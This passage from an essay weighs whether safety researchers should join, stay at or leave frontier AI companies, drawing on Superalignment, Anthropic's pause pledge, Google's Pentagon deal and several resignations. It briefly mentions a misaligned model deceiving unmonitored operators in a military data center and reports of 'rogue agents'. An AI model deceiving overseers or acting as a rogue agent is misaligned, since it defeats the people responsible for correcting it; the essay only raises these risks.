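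The same commenter thought that even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking, since a worried person would fill a place that would otherwise go to an unworried one. The older chemist gave George nearly the same argument. It depends on the worried person staying worried after several years of doing the work and being promoted for it.

Ellen replied that people shouldn't treat taking these jobs as a series of individual decisions. If 80,000 Hours and similar organizations stopped recommending them, a whole community might conclude that the companies had broken their side of the bargain. He would rather see less talented people join. This answers the replaceability argument fairly well, because a company can easily replace one researcher who refuses but not several hundred who refuse together. A collective refusal would also leave the most dangerous models with weaker safety teams, and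 Ellen offers little evidence that the damage to the companies' reputation would slow them enough to make up for that.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that one more researcher won't improve the odds much, and that a binding agreement might prevent her from sharing any important discovery outside the company.

80,000 Hours told Ellen that it disagreed, and that for some readers even a job outside safety could be the best career step. Its advice, last substantially updated in August 2024, is "it's complicated". It thinks some jobs in safety research, security and governance may be among the most useful anywhere, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. It advises people to avoid most other roles unless they trust the company's leadership a great deal. With some exceptions, it advises against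 work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI. It also advises anyone who joins to keep friends outside the company and be ready to quit.

80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and the article does warn that one of these companies could cause an existential catastrophe. It is harder to dismiss Ellen's practical complaint that people can click straight from the organization's job board to a company's application page without seeing the warnings.

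A more recent page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, tells employees of frontier companies that they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI: current employees whose concerns led the company to make commitments about its political activities, a person who left for the British government's AI Security Institute, and another who left to found a research group.

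### A calculation with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose Ruth's monitor lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.010 percentage points. If she hadn't taken the job, the next candidate would have achieved 80 percent of that, or 0.008 points, so she adds 0.002 points.

Her work also has side effects. The monitor reassures customers, and the extra revenue speeds up the next model, which adds 0.003 points of risk. Half of that risk would have arisen without her, so she is responsible for the other 0.0015 points.

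| Percentage points of catastrophe risk | With Ruth | Without Ruth | Difference she makes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed by the safety work | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Added by side effects | 0.003 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Net reduction | 0.007 | 0.0065 | 0.0005 |

Ruth might look at the first column and credit herself with reducing the risk by 0.007 percentage points. The difference she makes is one fourteenth of that, or 0.0005 percentage points. That is still worth a lot if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, because reducing the risk by five in a million would save 40,000 lives on average.

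But the result is sensitive to these estimates. If the side effects are twice as large, her share of them is 0.003 points, and she does 0.001 points of net harm. If the next candidate would have been 85 percent as good instead of 80, her net benefit disappears. Neither Ruth nor any hiring manager can measure that difference. She also has to compare the job with what she would otherwise do. If she could cut the risk by 0.001 points at a nonprofit, joining the company would be a mistake even on the original figures.

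The 80 percent figure also depends on other good candidates continuing to apply. If they all followed Ellen's advice, the next candidate might be only 20 percent as good, and Ruth's safety work would make a much larger difference. So the value of her joining depends partly on how many people like her refuse to join.

On Kutz's view, Ruth's accountability doesn't depend on whether her work does more good than harm. Doubling the side effects turns a small benefit into a larger harm, but Ruth is still doing the same work, for the same reasons, as part of the same effort to build and release frontier models. If that effort wrongs the people it endangers, she is accountable for her part in it on either set of figures, just as the airman is accountable whether or not his bombs made the fire worse. If the effort isn't wrong, larger side effects from her work don't make her an accomplice.

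Lepora and Goodin fall somewhere in between. For them, larger side effects would mean a larger contribution and so more blame. But they would count the whole 0.003 points as Ruth's contribution, even if someone else would have supplied half of it without her.

The calculation still matters for deciding whether to stay. If Ruth works out, as well as anyone can, that the world is slightly safer with her in the job, she could be right to keep it. But she would still owe an answer to a stranger who asked why she helped a company risk his life, and "someone else would have done it" would be a weak answer.

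## Broken company commitments and the sense of betrayal

Ruth might judge her own part differently if her company had made her a promise. Suppose that when the chief executive recruited her, he promised in writing that the company would not release any model before her team had approved it. She turned down a university post because of that promise. Two years later, the company releases a model her team has not approved.

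She gave up the university for a job whose terms turned out to be different, and she has been telling friends that they could trust the company because of the approval rule. The promise was also part of why she thought it was all right to work there. If it was empty, she has spent two years contributing on terms she would have refused. The executive can't cancel the promise just by changing his mind, since normally only the person who received it can release him from it.

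Ruth could feel just as bad without anyone having betrayed her. If she had hoped for a team of thirty and got six, but nobody had mentioned thirty, she would only be disappointed. Or the company might find the approval rule unworkable, tell staff before the next release, explain why, and bring in outside testers instead. People hired under the old rule could fairly complain, but nobody would have deceived them. It looks much more like betrayal if the executive drops the rule as soon as it works against his interests and lets her go on believing it still applies.

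Sometimes people disagree about whether a company made a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly left talks with Dario Amodei believing the company was committed to not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. The writer Gwern Branwen says he got a similar impression from a long conversation with Amodei in 2022. Some Anthropic employees later said this had never been an explicit commitment, and in March 2024 the company released a model that, by its own account, pushed the frontier. If those employees are right, Anthropic did not break a promise. Knowingly letting an investor or a recruit rely on a false impression may still wrong them, but outsiders cannot check what Amodei said in those conversations.

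### Psychological contract breach

Organizational psychologists have studied this kind of grievance for decades, mostly in ordinary jobs. Denise Rousseau gave the idea of a "psychological contract" its modern form in *Psychological and Implied Contracts in Organizations* (1989). The contract is what an employee believes she and her employer owe each other, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A breach occurs when she concludes that the employer hasn't met its obligations.

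In *When Employees Feel Betrayed* (1997), Elizabeth Morrison and Sandra Robinson distinguish an employee's conclusion that the employer has failed to meet an obligation, which they call perceived breach, from the anger and sense of betrayal that may follow, which they call violation. They think breaches have two main sources. An employer may knowingly fail to meet an obligation because it can't or won't, or the two sides may have understood the obligation differently from the start. People tend to be angrier when they think the employer could have kept its word and chose not to.

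Employees often believe their employer has broken a promise. When Robinson and Rousseau surveyed 128 management graduates two years into their jobs, about 55 percent said their employer had done so. Zhao and colleagues combined 51 studies in 2007 and found that people who perceived a breach were less satisfied and thought more about quitting, but found no significant link with actually quitting. A company's low attrition is therefore weak evidence that its staff think it has kept its promises.

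Much of this research is about pay, promotion and training. *Violations of Principle* (2003), by Jeffery Thompson and Stuart Bunderson, is more relevant to safety staff. It argues that some people work partly for a cause and believe their employer owes them support for that cause. A researcher who is well paid and kindly treated could therefore still perceive a breach if her company abandoned the cause. The argument is theoretical, but it fits what several people who left AI companies have said.

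These researchers study what employees believe, and an employee can sincerely believe that an employer broke a promise nobody made. For Shay, betrayal occurs when someone with legitimate authority violates a shared sense of what's right in a high-stakes situation, so it also depends on what that person did.

### The Superalignment team's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The offer was generous because experiments on large models need many chips, and safety researchers have to compete for them with colleagues whose work brings in revenue.

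The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike announced in May 2024 that they were leaving. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes a series of posts in which Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking point". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The following week, Kahn reported in a second article that the team had never come close to its 20 percent and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

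The promise was vaguer than it sounds. If OpenAI had, to use invented numbers, 100,000 chips in July 2023 and 400,000 a year later, a fifth of the first figure would be 20,000 chips, or only 5 percent of the second. The company could also have meant to provide most of the computing power towards the end of the four years. An executive might have thought the team was on schedule while the team thought he had broken the promise, but that wouldn't explain why leaders kept turning down requests, if Kahn's sources are right. Once OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research, it could no longer make up the shortfall to that team.

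The case easily meets two of Shay's conditions. OpenAI's leaders had authority over the chips, and Leike thought the company was "shouldering an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity". Whether they betrayed him depends on what they intended. If they never meant to provide the promised chips, or changed their minds without saying so, the case fits Shay's definition well. If they ran short of chips because demand for their products kept growing, they broke a promise but perhaps didn't betray anyone. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

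Leike's posts describe a long disagreement about priorities, and he didn't call it a betrayal. Sutskever, who had led the same team, left saying he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence "that is both safe and beneficial".

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be and set out the safeguards each level needed. Under the policy, the company would pause training if its models became more powerful faster than its safeguards improved, and wait until the safeguards caught up. A recruit who worried about working at a frontier AI company could take some comfort from this commitment.

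The pledge always had exceptions, and these widened over time. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state coming close to causing a global catastrophe. By late 2024 it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. It publishes its plans for better safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes the dangers of its models in Risk Reports.

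Jared Kaplan defended the change with the usual argument that if one company stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on. If he is right, keeping the old pledge could have harmed the people it was supposed to protect, and it would be odd to insist on it for the sake of honor.

Before version 3.0 came out, critics of Anthropic had questioned this kind of reasoning by asking its employees whether leaders who badly needed to justify dropping a promise would ever fail to find a reason. It's a fair question, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. Competition was the most obvious reason it might one day want to break the pledge, so a pledge it could drop because of competition was never worth much. A company in a close race will also seldom have a significant lead.

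The change meets two of Shay's conditions for moral injury, because the stakes were high and the people who made it had the authority to do so. But they announced it, published the new text and gave a reason that they may well believe, so it looks more like a reasoned change of policy than a betrayal. Someone who joined in 2023 because of the pledge has the strongest grounds for complaint. Most of Anthropic's present staff arrived after 2024, when the exceptions were already wider, and someone hired in the summer of 2026 joined under the new policy.

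Two days after the new version took effect, Anthropic kept a different commitment despite serious consequences. The Pentagon wanted it to give up its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic refused, the Pentagon carried out the threat, and the company went to court. Employees that week had good evidence both for trusting Anthropic's promises and for doubting them.

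### Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

The Pentagon was asking other AI companies for similar terms. Alexander Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop Google from agreeing to them. Most of what follows comes from *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations.

Turner thought Google had already promised not to make deals like the one DeepMind made with the Pentagon. His *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* says that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to keep the company's technology out of military use. In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google abandoned the work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. That year Google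 also published AI principles that ruled out applications including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean also signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

Turner had joined by mid-2024, while all of this was still in place, though he doesn't say it was why he came. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that in May 2024 about 200 of his colleagues, some 5 percent of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote.

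Turner's campaign began in January 2026, after Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in that department. He emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but none replied. When the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic became news in February, he wrote a petition asking Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to do everything he could to stop a deal without limits on weapons and surveillance. A few friends helped him gather about 250 signatures from colleagues within a day or two.

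Turner judged that Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but could hardly do without Dean. In March, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon and had lunch with Turner. Turner won't describe the conversation, but he had brought a 25-page proposal, written partly on vacation days, so that Dean would have something specific to ask for.

The proposal's first main rule would keep Google's AI out of systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack. The second would prohibit using it to turn bulk data into files on people who were not already under investigation. The chief scientist would choose a seven-member body to review contracts and advise on them, with two seats for the cloud business. Any delay would be limited to ten days. Managers could overrule the body, but a yearly report to AI staff would record that they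 had. The request was modest in some ways, since it left room for missile defense, logistics and much intelligence work.

On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it. Turner says their staff seemed excited but warned him that an answer would take months. He says he never received an assessment. Meanwhile, senior managers assured him that Google wouldn't sign a deal for "all lawful use", and he wrote a memo explaining why he thought it would.

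In late April more than 600 Google employees, including Turner, signed a letter asking the company to refuse all classified work. Turner then learned from a group chat at 11:45 at night that Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon. The deal allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company* reports that the deal includes language that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Turner wrote in a post at the time that Google had also committed to modify its safety filters at the government's request (Fortune, 2026).

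After that, Turner writes, "I just couldn't do any more work". When he next went to the office, it felt like visiting his old high school. He left in June without another job and published his account on 15 July. He had been thinking about leaving since February, and he believes he would have stayed only a few more months if Google had refused.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, had a similar reaction. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and vacation days, and resigned in October. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, also quit over the deal. TechRadar's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* describes a letter to colleagues in which he called his decision "unavoidable". None of this shows moral injury, which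 would require lasting harm. Turner and Liguori describe stopping work they could no longer justify to themselves, which may be healthier than carrying on.

Google denies that it has abandoned its principles. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that the company had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days", according to Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. In May a spokesperson said Google still shared the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, citing Business Insider, reports that the company also says it was receptive to Turner's ideas. Hassabis told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that "nothing's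 changed about our principles", because the test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

Turner himself provides one piece of evidence in Google's favor. In February the company dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records of an internal ethics review before the decision, so Google was still willing to turn down some weapons work.

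Turner's dispute with Google was mostly about military use, and only a little about the race to build powerful AI. He was angry about the shootings in Minneapolis and afraid of AI-directed killing and mass profiling. He also argued that a sealed military data center might have nobody trained to read a model's reasoning for signs of deception, which could help a misaligned model cause a catastrophe. His case shows how a safety researcher can react when an employer drops a commitment, but it shows little about how people feel when they stay at a company they think is racing towards disaster.

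Shay's conditions partly fit this case. Google's leaders had authority over Turner, and weapons that kill without human control involve very high stakes. It is harder to say what the leaders betrayed. Google had openly withdrawn its ban on weapons more than a year before the deal, so that promise no longer stood by 2026. The 2018 pledge still stood, at least for the individuals who had never renounced it, but it covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Selling a general-purpose model to an army that wants such weapons is not clearly the same as supporting them. Turner replies that Google gave up its ability to find out whether it was supporting them, and that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". This seems right, but it makes Google reckless rather than certainly in breach of the pledge.

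His complaints about honesty are stronger. Google's principles once listed things the company would not do, and after Hassabis helped remove part of that list, he said that nothing had changed. An employee who had relied on the list would have good reason to feel misled, even if Hassabis sincerely thinks that weighing benefits against harms was always the real principle. The managers who said that Google wouldn't sign are harder to judge, because they may have made a wrong prediction rather than broken a promise.

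Turner also accuses people outside Google of letting him down. An association of AI researchers promised its members a poll on the Anthropic dispute, and he paid $75 to join so that he could vote. The poll never took place, and the association refunded his money. The association had no authority over him, so the episode was at most a broken promise and does not meet Shay's definition of moral injury.

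### Whether a pledge-signer may stay

In a short version of the essay, posted as turntrout, Turner argues that people who signed the 2018 pledge and stayed after the deal had three honest options: "explain, renounce the pledge, or quit". He thinks staying silently harms more than the signer's reputation, because if people who promised never to support autonomous weapons do nothing when their company signs such a deal, governments and executives learn that they can ignore the next pledge too.

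If a signer objects that the contract doesn't breach the pledge, Turner would only ask him to explain why in public. The better objection is that a signer may be keeping the pledge by fighting for it in private. Suppose a vice president is trying to get a binding limit on targeting into the next contract. If she publicly explains why she thinks the present contract is tolerable, she undercuts her own case, and if she announces that it isn't, the executives may stop inviting her to the meetings. A few months of silence might be the best way for her to keep her word.

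Turner answers that insiders at Google had their chance and got no binding terms. That counts against the people who negotiated this contract, but it doesn't show that nobody could improve the next one. His demand is more reasonable with a time limit. A signer can keep quiet to protect an ongoing negotiation, but after a year or two without results, her colleagues can't tell whether she is still fighting privately or has given up, and she may find it hard to tell, too.

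Dean left Google in August 2026. Turner added a note to his essay welcoming the departure as honoring the pledge, while acknowledging that no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal. Dean gave a different reason, according to *Who is Jeff Dean?* (2026), which was that he and three colleagues wanted to automate scientific research in a smaller setting. The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026) reports that Google is helping to fund their start-up. Turner considers quitting an honest path even without an explanation, but when a signer quits for unrelated reasons, colleagues who relied on the pledge still can't tell whether it means anything.

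## Staying silent, speaking out and resigning

After her company releases a model that her team has not approved, Ruth can keep quiet, object or resign. Her loyalty and her conscience may conflict. Loyalty is an attachment to particular people or an organization that makes someone stay with them when she could do better elsewhere. Conscience is her judgment of what she may and may not do, along with the discomfort she feels when she acts against it. Ruth's loyalties may also conflict with each other. If she resigns out of loyalty to the cause of AI safety, she leaves her teammates to handle the next release without her.

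### Hirschman's model

The economist Albert Hirschman studied such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organization gets worse, its customers or members can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Exit is often easy, as when someone who dislikes a bakery's bread buys from another bakery without explaining why. Voice takes effort and may fail, so people use it mainly when they would lose a lot by leaving or when they think somebody will listen.

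Loyal members put up with more before they leave, and because they want the organization to recover, they have a reason to complain in the meantime. Staying longer helps the organization only if they speak up. Speaking up may also spare them some of what Jameton called reactive distress.

Complaints get much of their force from the possibility that the person complaining will leave, because a manager can safely ignore someone who never will. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Altman was back within five days of being fired. The employees had jobs to go to and acted together, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. A safety researcher who threatens to leave alone may also have another job to go to, but her employer can usually carry on without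 her.

Actually leaving can weaken voice. Hirschman's best-known example is the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest, while public money covered their deficits. Something similar could happen to a safety team. Suppose four of its ten members would refuse to approve a risky release. Three of them resign over one such release, and the company replaces them with people who knew about that release when they applied. Perhaps only one person then refuses to approve the next risky release.

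Hirschman also saw that people can leave an organization and still be affected by what it does. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated at the public school. Ruth's resignation wouldn't protect her from a model that killed everyone, so she has a reason to stay and fight that the bakery's customer lacks. But this reason grows stronger as the organization gets worse, and a person who stays to prevent something worse may never leave. Hirschman was thinking partly of officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but remained in Lyndon Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and found it easy to listen politely and carry on.

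### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon did capabilities work and was not on the safety staff. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026, reportedly because he thought it was more open about safety. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* dates the move to May, while paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) cites the Daily Caller and dates it to July.

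According to Mint, Coxon first told his bosses at Anthropic about his concerns and considered moving to a safety role. He decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". His reasoning is close to Kutz's. People from these companies rarely apply the idea of complicity to safety work so directly, but Coxon was describing a job he had turned down, and people who do that job may feel differently.

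On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, most of which appear in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers privately admitted to fears that they toned down for the press. He called entering the race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

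He was hopeful about agreements between American companies and thought incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made them more likely. He added that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by asking researchers at the companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

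Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon failed to say what anyone should do about the danger. This is only partly fair. Coxon suggested pacing agreements and a possible ban, but didn't explain who would enforce them.

Coxon left Anthropic before any of his equity had vested, paddo reports, and Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. People who give up that much probably mean what they say, but their sacrifice doesn't make their forecasts more accurate. Coxon was also at Anthropic for only a few months, which limits what he could have learned about it. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had found its safety efforts sincere, according to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He had nevertheless concluded that no company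 could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here" and confirmed that he and his colleagues really believe AI could kill everyone, but he didn't repeat Coxon's charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. He wrote that the company was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low. He feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, and he said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

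Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Marks said they keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would get ahead. According to paddo, who cites another Fortune article, Marks and a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and two members of OpenAI's safety staff posted that the companies should slow down.

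Stanciuc sees Coxon and Hubinger as disagreeing about whether the argument for racing is good enough to justify staying. That seems right, but their jobs also differed. Coxon, who left Anthropic, had helped make its models more powerful, while Hubinger, who stayed, is the head of its alignment science. Someone could therefore consistently think that both men chose correctly.

Coxon's resignation probably drew more attention because other people stayed. By paddo's count, his first post had 169 million views within five days, against about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. paddo thinks the difference came from current employees who confirmed the warning. A company can hardly dismiss its own head of alignment science as disgruntled, as it can a single former employee. The recent Hugging Face attack could also explain the difference, as could the exclusive interview with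 Coxon that the Wall Street Journal published 18 minutes before he posted.

Huamani (2026) reports in *'Gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic did not immediately answer the Associated Press. According to paddo, the company told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. On 13 September, Dario Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Mint's *'World has to work together...'* also quotes him as saying that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible developer and was criticizing the industry as a whole. Coxon's remarks to the Wall Street Journal are fairly close to Amodei's account, but his posts had said that neither company was acting responsibly.

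Amodei had published a plan the day before. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies from the early stages of training, and companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He also wanted governments to coordinate worldwide, including with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He and Coxon agreed much more about the danger than about the remedy. Amodei still thought that if Anthropic and its allies went too slowly, the wrong people would control the technology.

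Bernie Sanders responded by saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though paddo says Sanders was already drafting it. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation.

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, and Alexander Turner and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo joined remotely. Coxon said humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. In The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026), he blames a startup habit of moving fast and fixing things later, which he thinks works for a photo-sharing app but not for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council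 speaker's office warned it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of any fines the city recovered from AI companies because of their reports.

The bill would make speaking out less risky, which may matter more than it seemed to in September. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that OpenAI had earlier fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Morgan Dwyer, who represented OpenAI at the hearing, said she had not been involved and did not know whether that was why they were fired. She said the company had strong policies against retaliating when employees report safety concerns. Hubinger and Marks had been open about their opinions, which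 is different from revealing what a company's agents have done.

### Two other letters

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February 2026. In his resignation letter he wrote that he was proud of his work and had achieved what he had hoped to, but that the world was "in peril" from AI and a series of connected crises. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he felt called to writing and wanted to study for a poetry degree. He also remarked on how hard it is to live by one's values, but the passages Global News quotes don't name any action behind the remark, so it is unclear whether he thought Anthropic had done something wrong or he was describing a difficulty that people have everywhere.

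In the same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising strategy, including its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in the New York Times that people tell the chatbot about their illnesses and relationships, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. OpenAI could dispute this, limit how it uses the conversations or drop the advertisements. Sharma's letter was vague, so Anthropic had much less to respond to and could more easily express regret without changing anything. He may have had good reasons for being vague, including confidentiality, and he didn't owe the public a list of complaints.

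The July letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for tools to slow AI development, was a way to speak out without resigning. According to the Greek news site Insider.gr, its more than 1,300 signatories wrote that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, build safeguards and strengthen oversight. They also warned that competition made it hard for any company to do this alone.

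The signatories included Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and his counterpart at Meta. Their support came close to an endorsement from the companies, though an executive can sign a letter without committing his company to anything. It also made signing safe for employees. Once Ruth's chief executive has signed, she can add her name without choosing between loyalty and conscience, so outsiders can learn little from her signature about what she would do in a dispute with him. The letter requested only the option to slow down. People can want that option while disagreeing completely about when to use it, and some of the signatories may never want to.

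### A seat at the table

People who stay often say that they have more influence inside. Demis Hassabis gives a detailed version of this argument in *The Infinity Machine*, a book about him and DeepMind. After Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind's founders tried and failed to negotiate a separate legal structure that would give it some independence. Hassabis came to think that such structures were less useful than he had hoped. A governance board, he said, "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and people who write firm rules years ahead will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He decided to build trust with Google instead. He reasoned that someone who is present when a safety question comes up can help decide it, and that the others will listen because they have succeeded together before.

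Parts of this argument are persuasive. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman in 2023 but couldn't keep him out. An insider also hears about decisions early, and may be able to fix a detail that no outsider would learn about.

Turner objects that an executive with a say in the company's decisions faces the same pressure as a board would, with worse incentives. His wealth, friendships and self-image all depend on the company, and nobody outside can see what he argued for. Hassabis held such a position when Google signed its Pentagon deal, and Turner asks when safety-minded insiders would win a binding term if they couldn't win a single one there.

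Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse. But that defense would fit any outcome, so it can't show whether his influence is real. Another reply is that Hassabis may not have wanted what Turner wanted. He has said publicly that a more dangerous world requires AI companies to work with governments. If he thought the deal was acceptable, the deal doesn't show that his position lacked power. Such a position gives influence to the person who holds it, and that person's opinions may change after years in the company.

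Ruth has much less influence than Hassabis. She could test whether staying is working by writing down in January what would convince her that it wasn't, such as two more releases over her team's objections, and showing the note to a friend outside the company. If both releases happen and she starts revising the note, the friend can point that out. The note could also strengthen her position if her manager learns that she might really leave.

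### Calling publicly for a stop

Some people who worry about AI risk think that a safety researcher who stays at her company but would prefer every company to stop, including her own, should say so in public. In their view, saying that AI is risky isn't enough, because politicians already hear that from the companies. They think that if she talks cheerfully on a podcast about her latest alignment method, listeners will conclude that the experts have things under control. One advocate says elected officials have told him they notice when companies warn of disaster but don't ask anyone to stop them.

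The advocates share Ellen's worry about safety-washing, and say researchers shouldn't give the impression that they approve. A researcher could mention at the start of an interview that she thinks the whole situation is reckless, then talk about her work. She doesn't have to believe a stop is likely. The advocates expect governments to make somewhat better decisions of many kinds if they understand what researchers think.

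A safety researcher at Google DeepMind doubted that employees speaking out publicly would matter much. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had already warned the public, and the researcher didn't see what a few less famous people would add. He said he would be shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of people at the companies agreed to call for a stop. Large companies let staff speak to journalists but expect them to be careful, and someone who causes an embarrassing headline may lose that permission. He was more worried that senior managers would start to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them about technical decisions. He thought a well-argued internal memo would do more good.

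The advocates replied that even a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. They also thought that if a company punished a researcher for stating a common expert opinion, she would learn something important about how much influence she had. A former OpenAI researcher added that his own fear had been out of proportion. For a while he had hardly cared whether he left the company, yet he was still scared of angering people enough to get fired.

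In September, Hubinger and Marks spoke more bluntly than most companies would like, and within a week their chief executive largely agreed with Coxon on television. This is some evidence against the fear that safety staff will lose influence if they speak frankly about danger, at least at Anthropic, where the leadership says similar things. It doesn't test the stronger proposal, because neither man's reported posts called for everyone to stop. The 1,300 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" don't test it either, because it asked only for the means to slow down.

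Ruth would not be a hypocrite if she said that every company should stop and then went back to testing models. Carlsmith published doubts nearly that strong when he joined Anthropic. But a researcher should call for a stop only if she believes in one. Some safety staff think a pause would make later progress more sudden, and they would be misleading people if they called for one.

### Whether companies changed what they did

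Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 after the petition and about a dozen resignations. This is still the clearest success of employee protest, but the ban on weapons work that followed lasted less than seven years, and the employees' letter of April 2026 didn't stop the Pentagon deal. Employees' protests may have slowed the deal, though. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because of the 2018 protests, and that Google employees' support for Anthropic's lawsuits had added to the officials' concerns.

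In 2023, OpenAI staff got the chief executive reinstated by threatening to leave, but this had little to do with making models safer. In 2024, the company released most former employees from their nondisparagement clauses after journalists and former staff exposed the clauses. Leike's resignation that year didn't save his team, and the company's leaders no longer had to hear his objections in meetings.

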